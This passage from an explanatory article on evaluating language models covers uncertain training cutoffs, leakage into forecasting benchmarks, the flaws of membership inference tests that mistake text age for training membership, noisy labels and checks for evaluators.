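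These estimates complicate the DeepSeek result. Pęzik and colleagues found the drop in July 2024 for an earlier version, DeepSeek-V3.1. If V3.2's knowledge also drops then, its training data may include few of the late-2024 outcomes that supposedly gave it an advantage.

A model can have different cutoffs for different sources. *Dated Data* (2024) estimates these cutoffs by comparing the probabilities a model gives to successive versions of the same material, such as Wikipedia. The version given the highest probability was often dated far from the model's stated cutoff, partly because new web crawls contain a lot of old text and developers remove duplicates imperfectly.

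A model's training data may also extend past its stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with an October 2023 cutoff when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it did not identify a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They caution that this could be a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October.

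The search of OLMo-2's training data showed that leakage is harder to detect when a model's knowledge ends before its stated cutoff. If the model's knowledge continues past that date, some questions dated after it may have leaked, which would make even the supposedly clean score too high.

### When a test for training data detects only age

The detectors mentioned earlier, which use a model's probabilities to guess whether a text was in its training data, perform membership inference. To evaluate such a method, researchers need texts that were in the training data and texts that weren't, and texts from after the cutoff are a convenient source of the second kind.

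Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five methods on models with public training data. When the training and unseen Wikipedia articles came from the same period, the best method had an AUC of 0.579 on the largest model. It reached 0.796 on the same model when the training articles dated from before March 2020 and the unseen articles from August 2023 onwards, so the improvement came from the newer articles.

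A likely reason is that the newer articles share less wording with the training data. On average, only 13.9% of their seven-word sequences also appeared in that data. For unseen articles from the same period as the training data, the paper gives 39.3% in one place and 32.5% in another. To test this explanation, Duan and colleagues kept only the unseen texts from the same period that had an overlap of at most 20%. On biomedical papers, one method's AUC rose from 0.512 to 0.792. Low overlap can therefore make a method look successful even when the dates don't differ.

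Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to separate training examples from other examples in eight published datasets using only the texts or image captions, without querying a model. In WikiMIA, the training texts are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and the others are from 2023 onwards. A rule based only on dates in the text identified 52.3% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. A classifier that used word counts identified 94.7%. The best published method, which did query a language model, identified 43.2%.

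The text differed even when the gap was only one month. Scientific papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a marker used in submissions to a conference with a March deadline. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the blind method identified 2.7% of the training papers, barely more than the 2.5% identified by the best existing method.

The blind classifiers had an advantage because they learned from labelled examples of both groups, which most of the published methods don't do. On a dataset of books, the blind classifier had an AUC of 0.914, compared with 0.880 for the best published method, but the blind classifier's AUC fell to 0.803 when no author appeared in both its training and test data. The results of Das and colleagues therefore show that these datasets can't be used to determine whether the published methods learn anything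 from the model.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark to remove this confusion. It uses OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and pairs unseen texts with training texts that resemble them in vocabulary and, where the information existed, in date and quality. A blind classifier had an average AUC of 0.50 on the benchmark, which is chance level. The best of 18 methods reached 0.68, and much of that performance came from three sets of mathematics problems.

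Without the matching, individual methods' AUCs changed by up to 0.42. On one collection of mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised one method's AUC by 0.29 and lowered another's by 0.31. Even 0.68 may be too high, because the benchmark includes only unseen texts that overlap little with the training data. Duan and colleagues had found that this kind of selection makes detection easier, and a classifier that counts words might not detect the difference.

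The date problem matters in copyright disputes, where an author wants to prove that a developer trained a model on a particular work. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that this proof needs a known false-positive rate, which is how often the test would accuse a developer who had not used the work. Testing the method on newer texts doesn't provide this rate, because those texts differ from the disputed work in ways other than their absence from the training data. Retraining the model without the work would be the direct solution, but outsiders can't do that.

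They recommend planting a random string before publication. Suppose a newspaper picks one of 1,000 codes uniformly at random and prints it in an article. A model that hasn't trained on the code has at most a 10 in 1,000 chance, or 1%, of ranking it among its ten most probable. Getting a model to reproduce a long passage is also good evidence that it trained on that passage. The registry numbers in the cancer-trial audit work similarly, but they reveal only that the training data included the trial, not that it included the outcome.

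### What the labels measure

Correct dates don't help if the label means something other than what readers assume. In the cancer trials, "stopped" rarely means that the treatment failed. Lack of benefit was cited for only 15.7% of the stopped trials in the full dataset, while trouble recruiting patients was cited for 28.1%. An AUC of 0.72 therefore measures how well a model forecasts completion, which depends heavily on money and recruitment. Fezzi also scored the original trials counting only those stopped for lack of benefit as stopped. The models ranked in the same order, but 94% of the trials now counted as completed, and no model's unadjusted probabilities had a better Brier score than a constant forecast.

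In other tests, people can't agree on the label. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, generated research questions in astronomy from papers published up to a cutoff, and had judges decide whether later papers had answered them. Two people who labelled the same 90 items independently had a kappa of only 0.17. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

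For example, if two people agree on 50% of items when chance alone would give 40%, kappa is 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or 0.17. Leading language models agreed with each other much more (kappa 0.60), so an evaluator who checked only their agreement would have greatly overestimated the labels' reliability.

Unreliable labels can also hide leakage. Suppose a model's true success rate is 60% before the cutoff and 40% after it, but 30% of the labels are wrong at random. The measured rates would be 54% and 46%, and the gap would shrink from 20 points to 8. Mao found that the share of a language model's questions that later papers answered was about the same on both sides of its training cutoff. With labels this noisy, that is weak evidence against memorisation. (Labels that depend on the model under test, as in the genetic variant challenge, cause a different problem.)

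### Checks before trusting the result

If a database keeps old versions, an evaluator can compare each input's original and current values and test whether the change predicts the outcome. This can rule out leakage as well as reveal it. In the cancer trials, after enrolment was removed from the inputs, replacing the current records with the original ones changed the language models' AUCs by no more than 0.014.

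A recognition probe should ask for something specific that the prompt doesn't contain, such as a registry number. If a model can supply it for an item created after the stated cutoff, the cutoff is wrong or the model has another source of information. This inference doesn't work for trials that ended after the cutoff, because their registry entries may have been created years earlier.

Baselines that don't use the model can measure two separate things. A classifier for telling older items from newer ones measures how much the two groups differ, and a simple forecaster measures how much of the score can be achieved without a language model. In Mao's test, judges found that later papers had taken up 96% of one model's questions in some way, compared with 73% of questions from random templates. The baseline's own inputs also need checking, as the tree in the trial audit shows.

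When a model's cutoff is uncertain, Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months or treating the release date as the cutoff. Even the release date is unsafe if the developer later adds newer facts to the model's standing instructions. Anthropic reportedly did this for a version of Claude with a November 2024 cutoff, whose instructions mentioned the January 2025 presidential inauguration. The version of GPT-5.5 in the cancer-trial audit dates from 23 April 2026, nearly five months after its stated cutoff, so using the release date would exclude every trial that ended between those dates.
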